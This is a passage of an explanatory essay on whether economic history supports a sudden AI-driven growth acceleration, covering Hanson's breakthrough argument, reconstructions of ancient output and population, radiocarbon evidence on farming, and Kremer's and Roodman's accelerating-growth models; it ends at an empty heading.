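# What economic history says about sudden change from AI, and why breakthroughs are hard to foresee from economic trends

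## What is being claimed, and the measures it rests on

The world economy has grown many times faster over the past two centuries than over any earlier period of similar length for which historians have estimates. They usually trace the acceleration to the Industrial Revolution, the shift to mechanised industry that began in Britain in the late eighteenth century. Some economists and AI researchers now think that artificial intelligence (AI) could set off another acceleration, larger and much quicker. Others read the same history and expect AI to spread slowly while the economy keeps growing at about its usual pace. The two camps also disagree about how sharply growth changed in the past, why it changed, and whether anyone watching the economic figures of the day could have seen the change coming.

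On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a short statement on AI and the economy. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The statement, printed in full in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), begins with the possibility that AI becomes radically more powerful within ten years. The resulting economic transformation could be "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". Korinek, an economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic, said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years.

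Within days the list of signatories was approaching 2,000. It ran from Paul Krugman on the political left to Niall Ferguson on the right, and Axios attributed that breadth to the text being "tight and vague". The text is indeed vague, using the verbs "may" and "could" and giving no growth rate or date for the transformation. The signatories also do not all want the same thing. Daron Acemoglu, one of the laureates, signed hoping to redirect AI research away from replacing workers. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected loudly. He granted that AI might have big effects but complained that policymakers could not sensibly steer a technology before they had any idea what they were doing.

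### The argument in three steps

The July statement compares AI with the Industrial Revolution but builds no argument on the comparison. The economist Robin Hanson had built one in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Stripped down, it runs as follows:

1. The growth rate of the world economy has jumped before, at least once.
2. Breakthroughs caused the jumps, and the economy's own figures did not foretell them.
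3. AI may be another such breakthrough.

If all of this holds, growth could jump again, and a long run of steady growth beforehand would be poor evidence against a jump. The three steps alone aren't enough to estimate when a jump would happen or how likely it is.

Hanson's main evidence that growth has jumped is the fall in the time world output takes to double. For most of the past 7,000 years, output doubled about every 900 years. Within the past few centuries, the doubling time fell to about 15 years, which makes growth about 60 times as fast. Hanson also counts an earlier jump, from hunting and gathering to farming, but concedes that the evidence is more speculative further back in time.

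Hanson holds that nearly all inventions, even fire, writing and computers, have left the growth rate unchanged. In his view, only "a few exceedingly rare innovations" have raised it, including one that led to farming and another that led to industry. These would be extreme cases of what the economic historian Joel Mokyr calls macroinventions, breakthroughs that open a new line of technology instead of improving an old one.

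AI is a candidate for causing sudden economic change because it might replace human labor. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could stand in for people would affect almost everything. Farming, energy and transport are each a small part of a rich economy, so an improvement confined to one of them cannot do much for the whole.

The argument depends most on its second step, which combines a claim about causes with a claim about foresight. Hanson admits that nobody knows precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution arose, so the decisive breakthrough is partly inferred from the size of the jump in growth. A sceptic can accept that growth sped up and still deny that any particular invention caused it. A larger economy has more people to think of improvements, so growth may simply have produced faster growth for millennia.

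*Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), a page from the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, argues that if growth during the Industrial Revolution was a highly improbable departure from the earlier trend, then new technologies can probably sometimes move the world economy by themselves. The Industrial Revolution is a much weaker precedent for AI if its growth continued that trend.

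### Output, income and growth rates

Economists measure the size of an economy by its output, the value of all the goods and services it produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. A country's output is called gross domestic product (GDP), and the world's is called gross world product (GWP). Output divided by population gives income per person. Output and income per person can grow at very different rates because output also depends on the size of the population. When changes are small, the growth rate of output is roughly the growth rate of population plus that of income per person. If population grows by 1 per cent and income per person by 2 per cent, output grows by about 3 per cent.

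An economy that grows at a constant percentage rate grows exponentially, taking the same number of years to double each time. The doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the annual growth rate in per cent, so output doubles in about 70 years at 1 per cent growth and about 20 years at 3.5 per cent. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, uses the term "explosive growth" for world output growing by 30 per cent a year, ten times its average pace since 1900. At that rate, output would double every two to three years.

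The table below compares some past growth rates. The English and British rates come from the reconstruction of national output in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* by Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010). The American rate comes from the trend line on a graph by the economist Charles Jones, discussed in the Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The 2025 rate is an International Monetary Fund (IMF) figure reported in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

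| Place and period | What grew | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, farming era | Output | about 0.08% | about 900 years | IEEE Spectrum |
| England, 1270–1700 | Income per person | 0.20% | about 350 years | Broadberry and colleagues |
| Great Britain, 1700–1870 | Income per person | 0.48% | about 145 years | Broadberry and colleagues |
| United States, since 1870 | Income per person | about 2% | about 35 years | Conversable Economist |
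| World, since 1900 | Output | about 3% | 20–30 years | Davidson |
| World, 2025 | Output | 3.5% | about 20 years | The Korea Times |

The rows mix two measures, so adjacent rows are not always directly comparable. Hanson's doubling time of 15 years for the industrial era looks a little short by recent standards. It implies growth of nearly 5 per cent a year, whereas growth averaged 3.7 per cent over 2000–19, according to the IMF's April outlook (IMF 2026). With a doubling time of 20 years, the industrial economy grows about 45 times as fast as the farming economy instead of 60 times, which barely weakens the argument.

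Small differences in these growth rates compound into very large differences in income. At 0.20 per cent a year, English income per person took 430 years to reach about 2.4 times its starting level. At 2 per cent a year, income grows nearly twentyfold in 150 years.

In a poor farming economy, a better plough or a new crop first makes people richer. More of their children then survive, and the population grows until income per person is back near where it began, because the same land has to feed more people. Economies that work this way are called Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who described the mechanism in 1798. Technical progress in such an economy leaves a larger population but not a richer one, so students of the distant past pay close attention to population figures. Angus Maddison, whose estimates much of this field relies on, called growth before 1820 "largely extensive" in *The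 World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), meaning that it came mostly from more people. He warned that the documents for those centuries are weaker and that estimates involve more conjecture.

Scholars disagree about how Malthusian the past was. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the background paper to that year's Nobel Prize in economics, gives the conventional picture, in which important discoveries sometimes improved people's lives but growth always stopped eventually. For Britain, Broadberry and colleagues' 2015 book instead describes a persistent upward trend in income per person, on which the Industrial Revolution later built. The trend was uneven, and they find some of the strongest growth during the Black Death crisis of the fourteenth century, as a Malthusian would expect, since the survivors had more land each.

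Two measures of efficiency also come up often. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the quantities of labour, capital and land do not account for, and economists calculate its growth as a remainder. Suppose that output grows by 3 per cent in a year, the stock of machines and buildings by 3 per cent and hours worked by 1.5 per cent, and that a third of income goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers. When their growth is weighted by those shares, capital and labour each contribute one percentage point, and the remaining point is TFP growth.

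People often treat that remainder as a measure of technical progress, though it also includes better organisation and measurement errors. Labour productivity can mislead too, at least over short periods. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, judges that the sharp rise and fall in American output per hour during the Covid pandemic was probably mostly spurious, caused by changes in who was working and how fully firms used their capacity.

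### Three meanings of "abrupt"

A change in the economy can be abrupt in three senses. It can be large, so that growth or living standards end up far from where they started. It can be fast, taking years rather than generations. Or it can be a change that a forecaster extrapolating the earlier trend would have missed. None of these implies the others. American income per person has risen nearly twentyfold since 1870, which is a large change, but it rose gradually and predictably, at about 2 per cent a year. The Great Depression was fast and could not have been foreseen from the trend, yet on Jones's graph income later climbs back to the same 2 per cent line.

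The Industrial Revolution was large but slow in calendar time. At 0.48 per cent a year, income per person in Britain would have risen by about a fifth over a working life of forty years, and a run of bad harvests could have hidden even that from the people living through it. Hanson nonetheless calls the transition sudden compared with the pace of the earlier economy, because it took a few centuries and the earlier economy took 900 years to double.

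Whether past growth predicted the Industrial Revolution depends on which trend is extended. Someone in 1700 who expected the farming era's growth rate to continue would have been badly wrong. But the growth rate may itself have been rising as the economy got bigger. AI Impacts explored this possibility by plotting gross world product against its doubling time, both on logarithmic scales, and found the Industrial Revolution "almost perfectly on trend". The project calls its analysis very crude and has no considered view on the matter.

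The July 2026 signatories raise the possibility of a large, fast change but take no position on whether economic trends would predict it. Hanson's three-step argument requires that past changes were large and could not be predicted from the trend, but it doesn't require that they were fast in calendar time. The Industrial Revolution is therefore not a direct precedent for a transformation within a few years. Hanson reaches such speeds by assuming that a new transition would be quick relative to today's much shorter doubling time. Korinek also presents the speed as a contrast with earlier technologies.

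### Steady growth and slow diffusion

The opposing reading starts from the American line, which begins in the 1870s, when Thomas Edison was starting his experiments with electric lighting. Electrification then transformed the economy, and cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet followed, but average growth stayed at about 2 per cent, and no invention since 1870 has permanently raised the long-run rate. Growth has varied over shorter periods. Syverson puts American labour productivity growth in the 2010s at about 1.5 per cent a year, roughly half its pace in the boom of 1995–2004.

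Hanson similarly reports that world growth was relatively steady between 1950 and 2003, and that no particular technology had much visible effect on the data. Hanson's theory is that this is normal because the world economy has so many interacting parts, each subject to diminishing returns, that even a very large improvement in one of them barely changes the total. In October 2026, with an AI boom well under way, the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1 per cent for that year and 3.4 per cent for 2027, The Korea Times reported.

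The other half of the case is that new technologies spread slowly. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) classes AI with steam, electricity and computing as a general-purpose technology, one that firms can use across most of the economy and that prompts further inventions. Such technologies have always taken time to have their full effect, because businesses and whole industries have to reorganise around them. Steam added little to British growth before 1830, because the industries that used it early were a small part of the economy. Kishtainy thinks AI may bring benefits sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did if it follows the pattern of computing, but not necessarily on the scale that optimists project.

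Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu state the argument fairly in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), though they disagree with its conclusion. If earlier technological revolutions are the right comparison, and none of them noticeably accelerated growth, then explosive growth from AI starts out unlikely. They answer that AI able to do most human work would differ in kind from electricity or the computer, because an economy could then build more labour as it now builds more machines. Steady growth also doesn't prove that those earlier inventions did little, because growth might have fallen below 2 per cent without them.

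Much of the disagreement is about which data series to use and how far back to look. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson accepts both that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years and that gross world product has accelerated greatly over 10,000 years. Jones doesn't treat the steady American trend as a forecast either. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects the acceleration to be limited by "weak links", the tasks that stay slow when machines have made the others fast. For example, a desktop computer today gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but doesn't make its owner 100 million times more productive.

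## How ancient output is estimated, and how reliable the estimates are

*Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (De Long, 1998) puts world output in 5000 BC at about $0.51 billion a year. The figure is in 1990 international dollars, a unit that holds purchasing power constant across countries and years. Many arguments about growth over thousands of years rest on De Long's series or on the population figures behind it. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) gets its doubling time of about 900 years for the farming economy by fitting curves to De Long's series.

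### From a head count to a world economy

De Long estimated ancient output by multiplying population by income per person. His population figure for 5000 BC, 5 million, comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who argued that larger populations produce more ideas and so grow faster. Income per person was harder to estimate because no records of it exist.

Maddison had estimated average world income from 1820 to 1992. De Long compared these estimates with population growth and found that the two rose together until about the Second World War. One extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. A Malthusian would expect that link, so De Long used it to estimate ancient incomes from the growth rates in Kremer's population figures. This gave an income of $381 per person for 5000 BC.

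De Long then adjusted for new goods. Maddison's method values past output at recent prices, which doesn't account for goods such as telephones that nobody in 1800 could buy at any price. De Long estimated that about three quarters of present-day spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" added an extra fourfold rise in income since then. Because the series ends at modern income levels, the steeper rise lowers the starting figure from $381 to $103 per person. For five million people, that gives a total of $0.51 billion.

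De Long published two alternative estimates. One omits the adjustment for new goods and puts output in 5000 BC at $1.91 billion. The other extends backwards Maddison's preferred assumption that income stayed constant near subsistence before 1500. It puts output in 5000 BC at $0.57 billion, or $115 a head.

The new-goods adjustment hardly changes growth rates before 1800, because it reduces all the earlier incomes by the same factor. But it raises growth during the Industrial Revolution, from 1.2 to 1.9 per cent a year between 1800 and 1900 in De Long's estimate of world output.

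De Long's income estimates for the distant past add no independent evidence, because he derived them from the population figures. In his preferred series, world income per person falls by a third between 1000 and 1300. The fall reflects a pause in Kremer's population estimates, which stand at 360 million in 1200, 1250 and 1300. In the constant-income version, De Long assumes that output before 1500 grew exactly as fast as population. The ancient output estimates can therefore be no more reliable than the population estimates. In Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), De Long reprinted the paper with a note that it was time to update it.

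### Where the head counts come from

Kremer used Edward Deevey's 1960 estimates for dates before 10,000 BC. Hanson called them speculations from a single source and replaced them with estimates from genetic studies. For most later dates, Kremer relied on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which mainly covers the period since 400 BC. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC, a period that includes most of the farming era, to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier.

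McEvedy and Jones admitted that their population figures were rough, joking that they hadn't pulled them out of the sky, or not often. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, notes that they based their estimate for before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today.

In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021) reconstructs how McEvedy and Jones filled in the rest of their population figures. In his account, they often started from a country's first census and worked backwards, though they rarely had the records of births, deaths and migration that this requires. For Burma, they had one count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, but they gave figures back to 400 BC. They assigned the same growth between AD 1 and 1000 to 35 per cent of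 countries. Elsewhere they based their estimates on their judgement of what sort of economy a place had and how many people it could feed. Economists who use those populations to measure how advanced an economy was are therefore partly measuring McEvedy and Jones's opinion of it.

Several other data sets give similar world totals, but this is weak evidence that the totals are right, because their compilers relied on earlier published estimates. Maddison took most pre-1500 populations from McEvedy and Jones. So did HYDE, a widely used database of historical population and land use, which Newberry describes as essentially identical to the atlas for earlier periods. Jean-Noël Biraben, who produced another standard series, admitted that he collated published figures, drew a curve through them and extended it into the past. De Long noted in 1998 that the closeness of the estimates does not mean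 that they are correct, "just that they are the same". An exception is Blaxter's 1986 estimate, which put the population around 5000 BC about eight times higher.

### How much the errors matter

In Kremer's series, world population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. The average growth rate between two dates is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two populations, divided by the number of years. Growth therefore averaged ln(170/4) ÷ 10,000, or about 0.038 per cent a year, from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and ln(425/170) ÷ 1,499, or about 0.061 per cent a year, from AD 1 to 1500. On these figures, growth appears to have sped up by more than half long before industrialisation.

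The table repeats the calculation with different populations for AD 1, leaving the other two dates alone.

| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC–AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1–1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.038% | 0.061% |
| 255 million (half as many again) | 0.042% | 0.034% |
| 113 million (a third fewer) | 0.033% | 0.088% |

Raising the AD 1 figure by half turns the acceleration into a slight slowdown, while lowering it by a third makes the acceleration much stronger. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's review, noted that an error of a factor of 1.5 matters this much and that the real error could easily be larger. For example, Guinnane reports that after decades of research, estimates of the population of North America north of Mexico before European contact still ranged from 1.2 to 6.1 million.

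McEvedy and Jones defended their population figure for AD 1 partly by arguing that it fitted the rising curve they expected population to follow, so nobody can use that figure to discover the curve's shape.

The acceleration also depends on where one divides the period. In Kremer's figures, population grows only from 4 to 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BC. It then grows by about 0.07 per cent a year until AD 1, a little faster than over the following 1,500 years. Researchers still fit curves to numbers like these. *Global population* (2024) reports growth of 0.0111 per cent a year until about 4800 BC and 0.0665 per cent for the next four thousand years, but the underlying population estimates are too rough to support such precise rates.

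Garfinkel also ran a regression on population data up to 1700 to see whether growth rose with population size. The result was compatible with no rise, though Garfinkel gave it little weight because the data were so poor. Garfinkel and Christiano disagreed about which model of growth to prefer when the data are this poor, but Christiano provisionally accepted that the figures between AD 1 and 1500 are mostly unreliable. Garfinkel thinks we can be confident that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that almost everything earlier is doubtful.

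### Counting dates instead of people

Archaeologists can estimate how a region's population changed without relying on McEvedy and Jones. Living things take in a radioactive form of carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can date charcoal, bone or nutshells by measuring how much is left. More people light more fires and throw away more bones, so if archaeologists gather thousands of dates from one region, the centuries with more dates should be those with more people.

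Each laboratory result gives a spread of possible years, and researchers add the spreads together. The height of the summed curve in any year indicates the population's size relative to other years, but not the actual number of people. Because older remains have had longer to rot or wash away, researchers also scale up the older part of the curve.

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, used this method to ask whether farmers had multiplied faster than foragers. They collected 7,986 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, dropped 86 with very large measurement errors, and fitted a constant growth rate to the curve between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, when the inhabitants lived by foraging. The rate was 0.041 per cent a year, give or take 0.003, or 0.053 per cent without the correction for lost material. The population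 stayed within a factor of 1.5 of the trend about 90 per cent of the time.

They then compared this rate with published radiocarbon studies of other continents, including one of Europe when its people were farming or taking up farming. The long-run rates agreed within the uncertainties, at around 0.04 per cent a year, which doubles a population in about 1,700 years. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming could not be directly linked to faster long-run growth, and that something common to all humans, such as the global climate or human biology, probably determined the rate. Bettinger (2016) endorsed both the method and the comparison in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, a commentary published alongside the study.

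Zahid and colleagues also fitted a growth rate to an early version of HYDE, got 0.043 per cent, and considered this independent confirmation. HYDE is independent of the radiocarbon data, but the agreement is very weak evidence, because HYDE's compilers give an error of 100 per cent for their figures between 12,000 and 2,000 years ago, and much of what they compiled is the guesswork described above.

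### Objections to the radiocarbon method

Foragers whom anthropologists have observed often grow in number by 1 to 2 per cent a year, dozens of times faster than the rate estimated from radiocarbon dates. Such growth cannot have lasted, because a band of 100 people growing at 1 per cent a year would number billions within 2,000 years. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, suspected that radiocarbon curves smooth out booms and crashes. They simulated a forager population that rose and fell in cycles of 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 artificial dates from it and built the usual summed curve. The curve did not show the cycles. It roughly tracked the average population, which in the simulation followed how much food the environment could supply.

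This undermines one part of the 2016 study, an estimate that women had about 4.11 births each. By Zahid and colleagues' own calculation, raising that to 4.15 would double the growth rate, so we can learn little about family life from the long-run rate. The comparison between foragers and farmers is less affected. Anyone interested in economic growth over millennia needs to know how the average changed, and Tallavaara and Jørgensen think the method does capture real long-term changes.

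The number of radiocarbon dates per person may also change when people change how they live. Farmers build different houses from foragers, burn different amounts of wood and leave different rubbish. Christiano therefore doubted that radiocarbon could track changes in growth across the transition from foraging to farming. The estimated growth rate also depends on the period chosen. Zahid and colleagues measured growth in Wyoming and Colorado over the 7,000 years in which the curve clearly rose; from 6,000 to 3,000 years ago it levelled off and then fell. They point out that the later decline does not appear in data for North America as a whole, but a longer period would have given a lower growth rate for their foragers.

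Where archaeologists dig also depends on their interests and budgets. In *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024) used p3k14c, a global database of radiocarbon dates. They found that southern Asia had many dates between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago but none before or after. They attributed this to patterns of research, and used only eight of their seventeen world regions.

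### Did farming speed up growth?

On Newberry's reading of the HYDE database, long-run population growth was roughly zero among hunter-gatherers, 0.1 per cent a year among farmers and 1 per cent a year after the Industrial Revolution. These figures fit the traditional view that growth sped up with farming and again with industry, but the near-zero rate before farming is weak evidence because, as Tallavaara and Jørgensen observe, people who compile world population curves usually assume the prehistoric part.

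Regional evidence for a surge is better. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, looked at the share of young people among the skeletons in prehistoric cemeteries, which rises when women have more children. This share rose after farming arrived, and it moved together with population growth estimated from radiocarbon dates, which also sped up. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) finds that population rose markedly when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago and peaked about 600 years later.

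These surges are consistent with Zahid and colleagues, who accept that farming could have caused short bursts of growth without changing the long-run trend. If farming lets a region support ten times as many people, and the region takes 1,000 years to fill up, its population grows by about 0.23 per cent a year for those 1,000 years and then returns to its old growth rate. If regions adopt farming at different times, world population can grow fairly steadily for thousands of years even though no single region's population does. Hanson's earlier jump, from hunting to farming, requires a lasting rise in the world's growth rate, which regional booms alone do not establish.

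Newer work makes farming look even less special. Lima and colleagues found a major upward shift in all eight of their regions, at dates ranging from about 10,400 years ago in the Middle East to 2,300 years ago in Australia, where people lived mainly by foraging. They modelled growth per generation as R − cx − w/x, where x is population, R the highest possible rate, c the strength of competition for resources and w the need for cooperation. Adding people speeds growth up when x is small, but crowding slows it down when x is large. They report repeated waves of this kind of growth, including eight in the Middle East over about 4,000 years. Some of these waves may not be real, because Zahid and colleagues found that several spikes lasting a few hundred years in their own curve probably came from the procedure for converting radiocarbon measurements into calendar years.

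In eastern North America, rapid population growth came before farming, the reverse of the traditional order. Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) reports that Brian Codding and Elic Weitzel studied more than 3,500 dates and found that the population nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago. People there domesticated plants only around 5,000 years ago, so crowding may have pushed them into farming. The review *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (2024) finds that even in the Fertile Crescent, where farming began much earlier, early farming populations grew about as fast as foraging populations in western North America. It also finds that farming's explosive potential is hard to detect for several thousand years.

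Genetic studies have not settled the matter. Newberry cites one that found a fivefold increase in population growth after the invention of agriculture, while Zahid and colleagues cite others that found the main population expansions came before it.

But growth must have been slower at some earlier stage. Zahid and colleagues calculate that if the population had grown by 0.04 per cent a year until it reached about a billion in 1800, only a few people would have been alive 50,000 years ago. Modern humans had already existed for well over 100,000 years by then. Growth could have sped up when people spread out of Africa, or when the climate became warm and stable about 12,000 years ago. A better climate would have helped foragers as well as making farming practical. If the climate raised the growth rate, the first great acceleration is not an example of a new technology transforming the economy.

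## The model in which growth has always been accelerating

Growth could also have sped up without a better climate or any decisive invention, because there were more people to think of improvements. In a Malthusian economy, each improvement feeds more people, some of whom think of further improvements. If this loop has run since prehistory, the Industrial Revolution was a late part of a very long acceleration.

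The loop works because ideas are non-rival, the economists' term for goods that any number of people can use at once. Only one family can plough a given field, but any number can copy its crop rotation, and devising the rotation takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a billion. A population ten times as large has ten times as many potential inventors, and each invention can raise everyone's output.

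### Kremer's model and its tests

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the loop into equations. Output in the simplest version is

Y = A · p^α

where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number below 1. Land is fixed, so doubling the population less than doubles output, and income per person falls.

Kremer then assumes that the economy is Malthusian, so income per person always returns to its usual level. This requires population to be proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), where 1 − α is land's share of income. Kremer generously puts that share at about a third, so a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 per cent more people.

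The other assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population. Since population grows in step with technology, a population twice as large grows at twice the rate. If technology improved at a fixed rate instead, population would grow exponentially.

The model applies to the world as a whole, or to parts of it that have no contact with each other. It doesn't imply that populous countries should grow faster than small ones, because ideas cross borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire but can use inventions made by at least as many people.

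Some independent evidence supports the Malthusian half of the loop. The economists Ashraf and Galor compared countries between AD 1 and 1500 and found that better technology and more productive land were associated with denser populations but had no significant effect on living standards.

Kremer tested the whole loop by comparing world population at 37 dates, from a million BC to 1980, with how fast it grew afterwards. For each additional billion people, the population grew about half a percentage point a year faster. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and dropping the data from before 200 BC barely changed it. Kremer also estimated the power of population to which the growth rate is proportional. The estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, close to the value of 1 in the simple model.

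The early population figures are partly guesswork, but Kremer argued that random errors would hide the relationship instead of creating it. If a figure is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. That defence doesn't cover non-random errors, such as when McEvedy and Jones chose a figure for AD 1 that suited the curve they expected.

A second test needs only rough figures. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas drowned the land bridges that had joined the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If each region started with similar technology and a population in proportion to its land, the larger ones should have advanced faster. By 1500, the regions' technology did rank in order of their size. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and calendars. Australians lived by hunting and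 gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of the much smaller Flinders Island nearby had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

Four regions can be ranked in 24 orders, so Kremer put the probability of this order arising by chance at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. Kremer also checked whether the model predicted the size of the gaps, by setting the strength of the loop to match the Old World's population density in 1500 and calculating the other regions' densities.

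| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model's predicted population densities are about right for Australia and Tasmania, but its prediction for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual density. It also requires a loop about six times as strong as the one in the world figures. Kremer thought both discrepancies might arise partly because the assumed starting population was too low. If the starting population is set at 10 million in 10,000 BC and sub-Saharan Africa is treated as a separate region, the predicted density for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

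The ranking is suggestive, but four or five regions are too few to separate the effect of population from everything else that comes with a large landmass. Eurasia, for example, also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The Tasmanians' loss of bone tools is harder to explain that way, since they had once known how to make them.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

Kremer's result is one case of a more general equation, which applies to output as well as population:

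g = s · y^B

Here y is the size of the economy, g is its growth rate, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is 0, the growth rate is the same at every size, so growth is exponential. If B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic. For example, if B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate, and if B is 0.5, the economy has to quadruple before its growth rate doubles.

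The economy can still accelerate when B is below 1, so ideas can get harder to find, up to a point, without ending the acceleration. Kremer considered a version in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so a given number of inventors produces smaller and smaller percentage gains. B then falls to about two thirds.

The equation has a strange consequence. In a year, output rises by g · y, which is s · y^(1+B). Consider the quantity y^(−B), which shrinks as the economy grows. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

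−B · y^(−B−1) · s · y^(1+B) = −B · s

The powers of y cancel, so y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year, and a positive quantity that does so must reach zero. But y^(−B) is zero only if y is infinite. The time this takes is the starting value of y^(−B) divided by B · s. Since s · y^B is the current growth rate g, that comes to

years to infinity = 1 / (B · g)

Starting from 3 per cent growth, the curve reaches infinity after about 61 years if B is 0.55, and after about 33 years if B is 1. In the second case, the first doubling takes nearly 17 years, the next about 8, and the next about 4. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into about 33 years.

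By the same formula, the growth rate at any point is 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left, so most of the acceleration comes very late. For B = 0.55, growth takes about 30 years to double from 3 to 6 per cent. It reaches 30 per cent, the threshold for explosive growth, after about 55 years, only six years before the end.

No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the infinity shows where the equation breaks down and is not a forecast. Roodman (2020) lists some of what the equation leaves out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. The equation treats every invention as spreading instantly, although firms take time to adopt new inventions. It also fixes how much people invest, even when their circumstances change, and ignores limits on energy and natural resources. When Roodman added exhaustible resources to a simulation,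 output took off and then collapsed.

With lags in adoption, growth in the model would not become infinite, but it would still accelerate. The important question is whether growth would rise far above any rate on record before one of the factors missing from the model stopped the acceleration.

### Adding random shocks

David Roodman did this work at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that wanted to know whether long-run history gave reason to expect another acceleration. In his regressions, Kremer had treated random events as errors added to each period's growth. But if growth depends on the size of the economy, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, so one early shock can shift the timing of all later growth by centuries.

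Roodman's model therefore adds a random shock at every moment and a term for the slow decay of what people have built or learned. Each run produces a different history of the world. In one, the economy takes off before 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't taken off by AD 5000.

The data run from 10,000 BC to 2019. Roodman puts gross world product at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people at $400 each, in 1990 dollars), and by 2019 it was $73.6 trillion. The model takes the output at one date and assigns a probability to every possible output at the next. Roodman chose the values of B and the other constants that made the recorded series most probable, giving the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. His preferred estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

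On this estimate, the median year in which the curve reaches infinity is 2047, give or take 16 years. The probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. Twelve thousand years of rough data cannot justify that much certainty. The probability is so small because the model assumes that B never changes, so the loop can never break.

The date also looks early compared with the 61 years calculated above. If we ignore the shocks and set B at 0.55, an infinity 28 years after 2019 implies growth of about 6.5 per cent in 2019 itself, but actual growth averaged 3.7 per cent over the preceding two decades.

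To test how much errors in the data mattered, Roodman scaled all the figures down, and then up, by larger margins for older figures. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the date between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that a general bias in the ancient figures would matter little. The result is less reassuring about an error at a single date, such as AD 1, because the test moved all the figures in the same direction.

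Roodman also tested whether the Industrial Revolution fitted the earlier pattern. He fitted the model using only data up to 1700, then simulated thousands of paths from 1700 to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulated results. If equally extreme low results are also counted, the probability of such a departure is about 0.1, which on its own is weak evidence against the model.

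But output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the model had been fitted to the earlier data. If the model were right, the percentiles would be scattered evenly between 0 and 100, without runs of high or low values. Instead there are three very high ones in a row, followed by low ones in recent decades. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably did break with the past. The Industrial Revolution looked almost perfectly on trend in the AI Impacts graph, but this test is stricter, and the accelerating model does less well on it.

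### What happened to the forecasts

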